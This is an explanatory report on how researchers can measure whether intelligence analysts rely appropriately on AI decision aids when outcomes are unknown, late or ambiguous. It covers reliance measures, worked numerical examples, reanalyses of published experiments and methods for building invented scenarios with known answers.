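# Measuring appropriate reliance when intelligence judgments lack ground truth

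## Why reliance on an aid is hard to score in intelligence work

Appropriate reliance means following a decision aid when its advice is better than one's own judgment, and not otherwise. An aid is any system that gives an analyst a recommendation, estimate or forecast, from an image classifier to a language-model assistant. Researchers usually measure appropriate reliance by giving people advice on tasks with known answers and counting how often they follow it when it is right and when it is wrong. Intelligence analysts, who assess foreign governments, armed groups and weapons programmes for officials, often work on questions whose answers nobody will confirm.

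Suppose a ministry asks an analyst whether an armed group will attack a border post this month. The analyst puts the chance at 20 percent. An AI assistant with access to the same reporting puts it at 70 percent. The analyst rereads the reporting, moves to 60 percent and submits the assessment. The ministry reinforces the post, and no attack comes. The group may never have planned one, or the reinforcements may have deterred it. Without knowing which, nobody can say whether the analyst was right to raise the estimate.

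Agencies are now building AI assistants into everyday analysis. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, described AI "coworkers" that would help draft key judgments (the main conclusions of a report), check drafts against agency standards and flag trends. Ellis said the tools would not do the analysts' thinking, though drafting a key judgment comes close to advising on it. The CIA had also used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said AI co-workers would be in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

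Other aids work at an earlier stage. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarise open sources, and the National Security Agency (NSA) automates speaker identification and translation in more than 90 languages, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*. The NSA wants more such help sifting data, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. These tools are harder to study than the assistant in the border case, because they often give no estimate to compare with the analyst's own. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021) describes systems that rank information so that analysts can skip the low-ranked items. An analyst who relies on such a system may never see what it wrongly ranked low.

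### Trust and reliance

Even without an answer in the border case, a researcher could record the analyst's first estimate, the aid's estimate and the final one. The researcher could then observe reliance, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a matter of whether people act on another party's advice. The paper describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to that party. Trust is an attitude, and researchers often measure it by questionnaire.

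How much people trust a system can differ from how much they rely on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, point out that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. People may also trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without examining its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' own ratings of their reliance on an AI system correlated with how often they followed its recommendations at r = .425, so the ratings accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour.

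Practitioners tend to discuss reliance as a matter of trust. McMahon (2024), then a serving US intelligence analyst, wrote in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that the adoption of a tool will fail without users' trust. That may well be true, but an agency could raise trust scores across its workforce and still not know whether analysts follow the aid on the right occasions.

### The four outcomes

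When an analyst and an aid disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right. The analyst then either follows the aid or does not, which gives four outcomes.

| | Analyst follows the advice | Analyst rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is correct** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Experimenters fill in this table by recording the analyst's first answer, showing the aid's advice and then recording the final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the version common in the field, which has its own names for some of the cells: "correct AI reliance" for accepting correct advice, "correct self-reliance" for rejecting wrong advice and "incorrect self-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. This version covers only cases in which the analyst's first answer differs from the aid's, because if the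 two agree from the start, the final answer cannot show whether the aid had any influence.

Every cell depends on knowing the correct answer. Without it, the rows merge, leaving only a count of advice followed and advice rejected. Researchers have good measures of that kind, such as how often people switch to the aid's answer or how far they move towards its estimate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) separates these descriptive measures from appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the advice was desirable or helpful. A high rate of agreement is particularly easy to misread. Raees and Papangelis note that people who accept everything from a highly accurate system will perform well, even though they are only complying with it.

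*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how knowing the correct answers helps researchers measure reliance. In this experiment, adding written explanations to the AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice also did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. The overall gain therefore does not show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. Without the answers, the researchers could have reported only how often people followed the AI.

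Scoring percentage estimates also requires knowing the outcome. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome coded 0 or 1, where lower is better. The analyst's move from 20 to 60 percent would have improved the score from 0.64 to 0.16 if the ministry had left the border post alone and an attack had followed, but worsened it from 0.04 to 0.36 if the group had stayed at home for its own reasons.

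### Why the truth arrives late, unclear or never

A judgment resolves when someone can mark it true or false under a stated rule. How often analysts' judgments resolve depends partly on the kind of judgment. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, reviewed about six years of internal reports from one division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. Of 3,881 judgments, 59.7 percent were plain forecasts, 15.0 percent were conditional forecasts, and 25.3 percent were explanations of past or continuing events. They eventually scored 1,514 of the 3,881. Analysts also assess hidden present facts, such as whether a country has a weapons programme.

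A dated forecast is the easiest to score. One Canadian example gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. After six months, a researcher could easily tell whether a war had started, though a decision that was never carried out would be harder to detect. Another forecast was that distrust would almost certainly keep a country and a group, both unnamed, from turning a relationship of convenience into a stronger alliance. It gave no date, though the coders could infer one from the report, and it did not specify how much cooperation would make the alliance "stronger". When outcomes in the Canadian set were ambiguous, it was usually because the wording was imprecise and some events supported the forecast while others contradicted it.

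Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, observe that most real-world forecasts are vague about the event, the degree of certainty or both. A vague degree of certainty is easier to fix than a vague event. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, argue that evaluators can collect many statements that use the same word and check how often they came true. They are responding to some scholars' argument that a statement such as "Iraq probably had weapons of mass destruction" can never count as accurate or inaccurate, because "probably" allows for either outcome. US analysts also have a fixed scale, set by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015) define "likely" as 55 to 80 percent.

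That scale helps with scoring, but it can hide reliance completely. If an analyst moves from 55 to 80 percent on an aid's advice, the published wording is "likely" both before and after, so a study that uses only finished reports would miss the change. Vaguely described events are a worse problem, because no scale applied afterwards can establish what the analyst meant by "a stronger alliance".

Conditional forecasts take the form "if X happens, then Y is likely", and they can't be scored if X never happens. The condition is often something a government might do, such as impose sanctions, and a forecast that sanctions would backfire gives the government a reason not to impose them. An aid that advises well on such questions could therefore leave very few cases that can be scored.

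Analysts explaining an event usually know what happened but may disagree about why. For example, they may all agree that a president dismissed the head of the army, but disagree over whether the cause was a plot, a quarrel about money or pressure from abroad. There is no set date on which the cause becomes public. A memoirist or defector may reveal it years later, or may give a self-serving account.

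A question about a hidden present fact has a definite answer, but the people who know it have reasons to conceal it. Martin, in *AI and expertise*, gives examples of what US officials cannot observe, such as another country's policy deliberations, an enemy's missile systems or a terrorist group's plotting. In 2007 a US National Intelligence Estimate, a report that represents the agencies' joint view, judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that someone with enough information could have confirmed or refuted this, since Iran either had or had not halted the programme. The information available at the time was insufficient to prove the judgment.

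Deception adds another difficulty. ODNI's standards list "possible denial and deception" among the things analysts should consider when they describe their sources. A government that plants false evidence can mislead both the analyst and the aid. It can also mislead a researcher who later looks for confirmation in the same channels, so that the case seems resolved but the answer is wrong.

Warnings can also change the events they concern. Mandel and Barnes contrast analysts, who do not make policy or intervene, with physicians, who treat patients between making a forecast and seeing the result. But the people who read analysts' reports do make policy and intervene. In the border case, a coder who followed the wording of the question would record "no attack" and count the aid's 70 percent as a poor estimate. If the reinforcements stopped the attack, that record would penalise the aid for a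 useful warning and the analyst for following it. The researcher would need to know what the group would have done if the post had not been reinforced.

Some outcomes are missing simply because nobody records them. Mandel, in an article for Policy Options, says that intelligence organisations hardly ever track how forecast events turned out, and attributes this to the time it takes. Unlike most other parts of the problem, this one can be fixed with more money and staff.

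### The outcome and the best judgment on the evidence

The outcome is what happened or was true. The best judgment on the evidence is the conclusion or probability that the information available at the time supported. A good analyst can reach that judgment and still be wrong about the outcome. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of a shuffled deck of cards, where it is sound to think that the top card will not be an ace, though it sometimes is.

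Suppose an aid gives an event an 80 percent chance, which is exactly what the evidence supports. The event will still fail to occur one time in five. If it occurs, an analyst who adopts the estimate gets a Brier score of 0.04, better than the 0.25 of an analyst who rejects it and stays at 50 percent. If it does not occur, the scores are 0.64 and 0.25, and rejecting the estimate looks like the better judgment. Over many such questions, the analyst who follows the aid averages 0.16, while the one who rejects it averages 0.25. Over only ten independent questions, however, the analyst who rejects this sound advice every time still has about one chance in eight of scoring better.

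Friedman and Zeckhauser's remedy is to score many estimates together, so that luck evens out. This works for judging an analyst or a team, but it does not make the individual entries in the four-outcome table more reliable. A table filled in from outcomes will still count one in five acceptances of that sound advice as over-reliance.

The two standards can differ for another reason when the fact is hidden. Iran's programme had either stopped or not, so chance could no longer affect the answer, but the evidence could be misleading. If a government stages the closure of a weapons site convincingly enough, the best judgment on the evidence is that the site has closed, even though it has not. Averaging over more cases will not remove this error if the same government is deceiving analysts in all of them.

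ODNI's standards call for the most accurate judgments possible "based on the information available and known information gaps", meaning the best judgment on the evidence. According to the standards, clear wording also permits a check on accuracy "when all necessary information is available", but for many questions that information never becomes available. Agencies also review whether analysts followed proper methods. In February 2026, the CIA announced the retraction or substantive revision of 19 reports that had failed its analytic standards and the requirement of political independence (CIA, 2026). Such reviews do not directly measure accuracy because, as Friedman and Zeckhauser observe, analysts can use excellent methods and still produce inaccurate estimates.

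Researchers studying reliance must specify which standard they score against, preferably before collecting data. Scoring against outcomes tests whether the aid brought analysts closer to the truth, and it requires many resolved cases. Scoring against the best judgment on the evidence tests whether analysts responded sensibly to the advice, but researchers must first establish what the evidence supported and whose evidence counts. If an aid has processed ten thousand intercepts that the analyst has not read, the right estimate may be 20 percent on the analyst's evidence alone and 70 percent on the combined evidence. The advice is itself evidence, and an analyst who knows the aid's record has reason to adjust their estimate before seeing any of the intercepts.

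### Substitutes for ground truth

Researchers score advice and judgments against the true answer, or ground truth. When it is missing, they have several substitutes. They can invent a scenario and fix its answer in advance, or use a past case whose outcome is now known. They can ask forecasting questions with a deadline and a stated rule for resolution, then wait. They can also have a panel of experts decide what the evidence supported and use the verdict as a proxy label, a stand-in for the outcome. Some designs vary the aid's accuracy on purpose to see whether reliance rises and falls with it, and statistical corrections can adjust for judgments that never resolve. These substitutes have different weaknesses. Researchers who invent a scenario know the answer for certain, but they also decide how tidy the evidence will be. A panel can assess a real hidden fact, but its members may share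 the analyst's mistakes about it.

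## Choosing a reliance measure and checking what it needs to know

A researcher who expects few judgments to resolve should check, before collecting data, how much information about the correct answers each reliance measure requires. The table shows this for the common measures. A disagreement case is one where the analyst's first answer differs from the aid's.

| Measure | Formula | Needs the first answer? | Needs to know about the truth |
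|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the aid's ÷ all final answers | No | Nothing |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the aid's answer ÷ disagreement cases | Yes | Nothing |
| Weight of advice | (Final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (aid's estimate − first estimate) | Yes | Nothing |
| Accuracy from always following the aid | Correct advice ÷ all advice | No | The aid's overall accuracy |
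| Response to accuracy | Switch fraction with a more accurate aid − switch fraction with a less accurate one | Yes | Each aid's overall accuracy |
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong advice followed ÷ wrong advice, in disagreement cases | Yes | The answer in each case |
| Under-reliance rate | Correct advice rejected ÷ correct advice, in disagreement cases | Yes | The answer in each case |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches from a wrong first answer to correct advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice | Yes | The answer in each case |
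| Relative self-reliance | Correct first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice | Yes | The answer in each case |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | Correct final answers in disagreement cases ÷ disagreement cases | Yes | The answer in each case |

The agreement fraction is the easiest measure to collect and the least informative, because it includes cases in which the analyst and the aid agreed from the start. The switch fraction excludes those cases, but it counts switches to wrong advice the same as switches to correct advice.

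Weight of advice applies to numerical estimates. In the border case, the analyst moved from 20 to 60 percent after seeing an estimate of 70, which gives a weight of 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. An analyst who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it scores 1. Moving away from the advice gives a negative weight, except in versions of the formula that use absolute distances. A small gap between the analyst's first estimate and the advice can produce an extreme weight. An analyst who starts at 68 percent, sees an estimate of 70 and settles on 74 gets a weight of 3, so a study should set a minimum gap in advance. On yes-or-no questions the weight can only be 0 or 1, and its average over the disagreement cases is the switch fraction.

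On two-option questions, relative AI reliance is 100 percent minus the under-reliance rate, and relative self-reliance is 100 percent minus the over-reliance rate, because either the analyst or the aid must be right whenever they disagree. With three or more options, both can be wrong. For example, an analyst may blame one armed group for an attack and the aid another, when a third group is responsible. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance exclude that case, but the over-reliance rate includes it as a case of wrong advice.

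Several of these measures also need more cases than they seem to. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people batches of six logic questions and made the aid wrong on two questions in each batch. Relative self-reliance counts only the wrong-advice questions that a participant first answered correctly, so each person's score on a batch rested on at most two cases. That is enough to compare large groups, as this study did, but it provides very little information about any one person.

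### Recording the first answer

Most of the measures require the analyst's first answer, which the researcher has to record before showing the aid's advice. If the researcher asks afterwards, the analyst already knows the aid's answer and may misremember their own.

An analyst with an AI coworker might normally start from its draft and never form a separate view. Asking for a first answer forces the analyst to form one, and some analysts will then defend it because they have committed to it. Researchers have used this procedure to reduce over-reliance, as He and colleagues note. A study that records first answers may therefore find less over-reliance than an agency will see in daily use.

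*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants gave a prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's prediction along with the question. Those who answered first followed the AI at closer to the ideal rate but were slightly worse at telling which of its recommendations to accept.

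A researcher can test for this effect by showing a randomly chosen group of analysts the advice from the start. The researcher cannot tell who in that group switched, but can compare the group's agreement fraction and final accuracy with those of the analysts who answered first to see whether asking for a first answer made a difference.

### A worked example with 200 disagreement cases

Suppose analysts and an aid disagree on 200 yes-or-no questions, all of which later resolve. The aid is right on 140 and wrong on 60.

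| | Analysts follow the aid | Analysts reject the aid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aid is right** | 112 | 28 | 140 |
| **Aid is wrong** | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| **Total** | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The switch fraction is 130 ÷ 200, or 65 percent. The under-reliance rate is 28 ÷ 140, or 20 percent, and the over-reliance rate is 18 ÷ 60, or 30 percent. Relative AI reliance is therefore 80 percent and relative self-reliance is 70 percent. The analysts' final answers are right in 112 + 42 = 154 cases, so accuracy after initial disagreement is 77 percent. They would have scored 70 percent by always following the aid and 30 percent by always keeping their first answers.

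Published rates are not always comparable with these, because researchers divide by different totals. Raees and Papangelis divide both kinds of error by all disagreement cases. By that formula over-reliance is 18 ÷ 200, or 9 percent, and under-reliance is 28 ÷ 200, or 14 percent, which reverses their order. Both results are correct. The analysts were more likely to follow a given piece of wrong advice than to reject a given piece of correct advice, but they received much more correct advice. A study should state its denominators and preferably print the full table.

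The over-reliance rate is also imprecise because it rests on only 60 cases. If the cases are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 20 to 43 percent for over-reliance and, with 140 cases, from about 14 to 27 percent for under-reliance. The intervals overlap, so this study could not establish that over-reliance was more common. A more accurate aid would make the over-reliance rate even less precise because it would give wrong advice in fewer cases.

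If none of the 200 questions had resolved, the researcher would have only the bottom row of the table. If a separate test had shown the aid to be right in 70 percent of disagreement cases, the researcher could also fill in the right-hand column, but not the four cells inside. Between 70 and 130 of the 130 recommendations that the analysts followed could be correct, so final accuracy could be anywhere from 35 to 95 percent. Analysts who followed the aid at random 65 percent of the time would score 56 percent on average. The same switch fraction and aid accuracy are therefore consistent with analysts choosing better than chance, at chance or worse than chance when to follow the aid.

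Even the 70 percent may be hard to obtain, because developers usually report an aid's accuracy on all cases. Suppose the 200 disagreements came from a set of 1,000 questions, and that in the other 800 cases the analyst and the aid agreed and were right 760 times. The aid's overall accuracy is then 90 percent, which would be a poor guide to its accuracy when an analyst disagrees. On two-option questions a researcher can work out the figure from overall records:

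accuracy in disagreement cases = ½ + (aid's overall accuracy − analysts' unaided accuracy) ÷ (2 × share of cases in disagreement)

Here the analysts are right 82 percent of the time without the aid and disagree with it on 20 percent of questions, so the result is 0.5 + 0.08 ÷ 0.4, or 70 percent. The formula requires the analysts' track record as well as the aid's, and few agencies keep one for their analysts.

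### Comparing analysts with an ideal decision-maker

The analysts' 77 percent beats always following the aid, but it does not show how much better they could have done. Guo and colleagues designed a framework to measure this, partly because they think the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to a contradiction.

Many experiments find that people using an AI system do better than people alone but worse than the system alone. This suggests they should have followed it more. Yet when researchers sort the errors by the usual definition, most of the loss often comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people should have followed the system less.

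For example, an aid might be right in 180 of 200 disagreement cases. The analysts follow 170 of the correct recommendations and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. They make 28 errors, 18 of which count as over-reliance. But if they had followed the aid every time, they would have made only 20 errors. Training these analysts to be more sceptical in general would probably lower their accuracy.

Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up how often analysts follow an aid with how well they can tell when to follow it. It also treats all mistakes alike, so an analyst who follows wrong advice that had a 51 percent chance of being right gets the same score as one who follows wrong advice that had a 5 percent chance.

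Their framework compares real people with an ideal decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the case, the person's first answer and the aid's answer, knows how often each is right in similar cases, and picks the answer with the higher expected score. That choice is a version of the best judgment on the evidence, limited to two candidate answers. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld similarly distinguish between grading reliance by its outcome and grading it by its strategy.

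Applying the framework to the 200 cases requires an extra assumption about what the analysts could see. Suppose they could see whether the aid had used intercepted communications. The aid used intercepts in 140 cases and was right in 126 of them. In the other 60 cases, it was right in 14. An ideal decision-maker would follow the aid when it used intercepts and reject it otherwise. They would be right in 126 of the 140 cases and 46 of the 60, for a total of 172.

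| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | How often the analysts follow the aid in disagreement cases | 65% |
| Appropriate reliance level | How often the ideal decision-maker follows it | 70% |
| Rational baseline | Accuracy from always following the aid or always keeping the first answer, whichever is better | 70% |
| Observed performance | Accuracy of the analysts' final answers | 77% |
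| Mis-reliant rational benchmark | Best expected accuracy for someone who follows the aid exactly as often as the analysts do | 82% |
| Rational benchmark | Accuracy of the ideal decision-maker | 86% |

The 82 percent comes from following the aid in 130 of the 140 cases with intercepts and rejecting it everywhere else. The distance from the baseline to the benchmark, here 16 points, is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sets of answers. The framework divides the analysts' shortfall into two parts:

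- Reliance loss is the cost of following the aid too often or too rarely: (86 − 82) ÷ 16, or 25 percent of the possible gain.
- Discrimination loss is the cost of following it in the wrong cases: (82 − 77) ÷ 16, or 31 percent.

The analysts achieved the remaining 44 percent. Adding cases where the analyst and the aid agreed would not change these shares, as long as the analysts kept the agreed answer.

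By this definition the analysts under-rely on the aid, since 65 percent is below 70. But this result depends on the assumption about intercepts. If the aid instead had intercepts in 120 cases, and was right in 114 of those and 26 of the other 80, the totals in the original table would stay the same. The ideal decision-maker would then follow the aid only 60 percent of the time, so the same analysts would over-rely on it.

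The benchmark therefore requires much more information than an over-reliance rate does. A researcher needs the outcome of each case, a record of what the analyst could see, and enough similar cases to estimate how often the aid is right in each kind. Intelligence questions seldom provide enough similar cases. For unique cases, Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, they treat every case as its own kind, so the ideal decision-maker always picks the right answer. For the lower bound, they use a computer to group similar cases and check that the groups predict well on data they held back.

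In the 200 cases, the upper bound gives a benchmark of 100 percent and a best score of 95 percent at the analysts' reliance level. Reliance loss is 5 ÷ 30, or 17 percent, and discrimination loss is 18 ÷ 30, or 60 percent. Part of that 60 percent is bad luck that no analyst could have foreseen, so a study that reports only the upper bound will make its analysts look less discerning than they are.

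The framework has been most useful for explaining results that overall accuracy left unclear. In an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the system somewhat too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from following the system on the wrong questions. This suggests that explanations that help people spot the system's errors would be more useful than general warnings about trusting it.

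They also reanalysed an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan on detecting fake hotel reviews. The AI system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers. Such an experiment can test whether people defer to a better system, but it reveals little about whether they know when to overrule it. A researcher can check for this problem in a pilot by comparing the baseline with the benchmark.

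The framework covers only a choice between two answers, so it does not apply to the analyst in the border case, who moved part of the way towards the aid's estimate. That analyst's answer needs a probability score instead.

### What existing studies have measured

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour and found 22, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 an over-reliance rate, 8 an under-reliance rate and 10 relative AI reliance. In at least part of the study, 20 recorded participants' first answers before showing them advice.

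The review sorts the studies into three views of reliance, which can give the same behaviour different names. Suppose an analyst and an aid start with the same wrong answer and the analyst keeps it. Under the "traditional" view, used in ten studies, this is over-reliance, even though the aid may have had no influence. The "appropriateness" view, also used in ten studies, excludes the case because the analyst and the aid didn't disagree. Under the "dominance" view, found in two studies, it is "detrimental reliance". Dropping a wrong answer in favour of correct advice is "beneficial over-reliance" under this last view, though most other researchers would call it appropriate. Because the labels vary, anyone comparing studies needs to check the formulas.

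In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices, often crowd workers doing tasks unrelated to their jobs. Seven studies used simulated AI systems. Most tasks had few options and a fixed answer. According to the review, generated text often has no single correct version, and researchers have barely begun to develop reliance measures for it. The percentages in this literature are therefore weak evidence about how an experienced analyst will use a drafting assistant, but the measures can still be used if the researcher turns the draft into specific judgments.

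Some evidence from experts comes from medicine. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), applied a set of measures to four studies of clinicians reading knee scans, heart traces, spinal X-rays and endoscopy videos. They report a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, though the four samples they describe add up to 314 clinicians. In every study, the clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI system's diagnosis and then gave a final one.

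One of their measures, the influence index, can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. It is the change in agreement with the AI system from the first decisions to the final ones, with both figures corrected for the agreement expected by chance. In the set of 1,000 questions above, analysts agreed with the AI system 80 percent of the time at first and 93 percent at the end. If yes and no answers are about equally common, chance-corrected agreement rises from 0.60 to 0.86, so the index is 0.26.

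The knee-scan study shows why this is better than counting agreement. The radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI system's in 71 percent of cases, but the influence index was zero. They agreed mostly because they had reached the same diagnosis on their own. In the X-ray study, agreement was 72 percent, but the index was 0.27, the highest of the four. That figure comes from only seven orthopaedists reading 12 images each, so it is much less certain than the endoscopy result of 0.13, which comes from 274 participants.

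The index cannot show whether the influence was good. If the analysts in the 200-case example had followed 70 correct recommendations and 60 wrong ones, the index would still be 0.26, while their accuracy in those cases would have fallen from 77 to 35 percent.

Campagner and colleagues' other measure, "appropriate influence", does use the correct answers. It compares how often people responded well to advice with how often they would have done so by chance. It also uses changes in confidence, so when a person and the advice agree on the correct answer, the response counts as good only if the person becomes more confident. The results are hard to interpret. In the X-ray study, the odds of a correct diagnosis doubled after clinicians saw the advice, yet appropriate influence was −0.22. The chance model assumes that confidence rises half the time and falls half the time, so people whose confidence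 stays the same on a correct answer score below chance. An analyst who was already certain of the correct answer would therefore lower the aid's score. For most studies, the over- and under-reliance rates are easier to defend.

### Reported and actual reliance among intelligence analysts

Experiments with intelligence professionals are rare. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) describes two that Hood ran during a fellowship at the US National Intelligence University. In one, imagery analysts counted four-door sedans in four blurry satellite photographs, with advice that supposedly came from an AI agent. Hood recruited 75 analysts, and 47 finished. Some saw a single recommended number, while others saw the output of six statistical models, with instructions for picking the one that fitted best. Hood treated the second format as more explainable.

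The recommended numbers were in fact random, with an average equal to the true count. Hood measured actual reliance as the distance between the analyst's answer and the advice, then surveyed analysts about their reliance. Analysts who saw the single number reported relying on the agent more (p = 0.06), but their answers were no closer to its advice (p = 0.26). Those who saw the model output were more accurate, with an average error of 3.94 cars against 6.06.

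In the other experiment, 124 current and former business analysts and editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency counted mistakes in written passages. The simpler format again led to higher reported reliance, this time clearly (p = 0.001), and again made no measurable difference to actual reliance (p = 0.78). The monograph's list of key findings includes a decrease in reported reliance with the simpler format, but its detailed results for both experiments show an increase.

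These experiments are good evidence that a survey can show a difference in reliance that behavioural measures do not confirm, but weaker evidence that actual reliance was the same in both groups. Hood's distance measure depends partly on skill. The advice centred on the true count, so among analysts who ignore it, those who count accurately will tend to give counts closer to it than those who count badly. The groups in the imagery experiment differed in accuracy, which could have hidden a real difference in reliance.

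The random advice would allow a better test, in which a researcher could measure how much the analysts' answers to the same photograph rise when the recommended number is one car higher. If they rise by 0.4 cars on average, the average weight of advice is 0.4. This test doesn't require a first answer, so it is useful when asking for one would disturb normal work. However, the researcher must deliberately alter the advice, and analysts may start ignoring the advice if some of it looks absurd.

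### When the aid answers a different question

All measures of over- and under-reliance assume that the analyst and the aid are assessing the same thing. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, argue that this is often false outside the laboratory. AI systems usually predict a recorded outcome, while people care about a broader condition that the records capture only partly. When a person overrides the system for that reason, a researcher who scores against the records will count the override as under-reliance.

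One example is a tool that helps social workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool predicts whether a child will be placed in foster care within two years. Social workers have reported overriding it partly because they are concerned with whether the child is safe now. Similarly, risk tools tend to rate young defendants as likely to be re-arrested. Judges sometimes release these defendants because they consider young people less culpable, and they may do so while fully accepting the tool's prediction.

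An intelligence aid could easily have the same problem. Suppose a developer trains the border-attack assistant on attacks reported in the press. The analyst wants to know whether the group intends to attack, and correctly concludes that it does. If the army arrests the fighters on the way, the press reports no attack, and the assistant's low estimate looks correct. The analyst's decision to reject that estimate then counts as under-reliance.

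Guerdan and colleagues identify two other ways records can mislead, besides recording the wrong thing. Past decisions may have changed the outcome, as when an investigation prevents abuse and the family is then recorded as low-risk. Records may also exist for only some cases. For example, courts can observe whether a defendant reoffends only if a judge releases them. Intelligence agencies have a similar problem when they learn the truth mainly about the sites they chose to inspect. Labels that are wrong for any of these reasons would shift every rate in the 200-case example.

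Managers who see a high under-reliance rate may press staff to follow a tool that predicts the wrong thing. The paper calls for ways to distinguish a bad override from a disagreement about what to predict, but it offers a framework rather than a tested method. Such a disagreement can't excuse every override, since an analyst who turns out to be wrong can always claim to have been answering a different question.

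A researcher can prevent much of the confusion by giving the analyst and the aid the same written question, with the same deadline and the same rule for resolving it. If the aid's question is fixed and differs from the analyst's, the researcher can ask analysts to state their reason for each override when they make it, before anyone knows the outcome. An analyst who writes "the fighters will probably be arrested first" is answering the aid's question and should be scored on it. One who writes "the group intends to attack, whether or not it succeeds" is answering a different question, so that override does not belong in the under-reliance rate.

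## Building invented scenarios with a known answer

A researcher who invents a scenario writes the question, the evidence and the answer together. The analyst and the aid then assess the same scenario, and the researcher can score their answers on the day of the experiment.

Researchers use two main designs. In a narrative with a planted fact, analysts read reports about an invented plot and work out who did what, and the researcher scores their answers against the facts of the story. In a probability task, analysts learn how common certain signs are and estimate the chance of an event. The researcher scores their estimates against the figure given by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. That figure is the best judgment on the evidence, so the researcher doesn't need to know whether the event happened.

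### Writing the plot and its traces

Suppose an armed group is getting drone engines through an invented port. Analysts must decide whether a freight company, a boatyard or a machinery dealer supplies the engines. The researcher could build the case in seven steps.

1. Write the hidden plot. The freight company imports the engines as pump parts, stores them in a rented warehouse and hands them over on two dates in March.
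2. Derive the traces. An event leaves a trace only where a person or system could have noticed it. The shipment leaves a customs entry, the warehouse a lease, and the handover a phone call between the company's manager and the group's mechanic.
3. Turn the traces into reports. Each report needs a date, a source and limits on what that source could know. A dock worker could describe the crates but not their contents. No single report should name the supplier.
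4. Add background material and false leads. Most reports concern ordinary port business. The boatyard belongs to the commander's cousin and imports small engines, so it looks guilty. The harbour office's records show that all those engines went into registered boats.
5. Fix the answer key before running the aid on the case. The key lists the answer, the reports that support it and the reports that rule out each rival.
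6. Pilot the case on people who work without the aid.
7. Check that the evidence supports the key and no rival answer.

The pilot shows whether the cases are too easy. Suppose analysts working alone get 95 percent of two-option questions right, the aid gets 75 percent right, and their errors are unrelated. Only about 4 questions in 100 will pair a wrong first answer with correct advice, which is too few to measure under-reliance. If the analysts instead get 60 percent right, 30 in 100 will do so, and another 15 will pair a correct first answer with wrong advice.

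For the final check, people who have not seen the key should each argue for one rival, using only the reports. The researcher can then remove reports one at a time. If removing the harbour records makes the boatyard as likely as the correct answer, that answer depends on one document, and an analyst who misses it will go wrong with or without the aid.

A mistake in a scenario's simulated traces can make the evidence support the wrong answer. In *Kierston & KierstonBench*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) describe a simulated city they built to test language models as investigators. In one case, a man reports his partner missing and says he was at home, but he had left his phone there and his car was on the road. In the first version, the phone kept placing calls and sending messages, which supported his story. Two of the seven models that ran only this version got full marks, compared with five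 of the nine that ran the corrected version. These were different models, so the correction may not explain the whole gap.

### The threat-stream method and the VAST datasets

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory, used a similar procedure to make test data for analysis software. *Creating realistic, scenario-based synthetic data for test and evaluation* (Whiting, Haack and Varley, 2008) describes the laboratory's Threat Stream Generator project. The team invented a scenario containing one or more threats, turned the threats into data elements and embedded these in other data. It could then check what the software found against what it had embedded.

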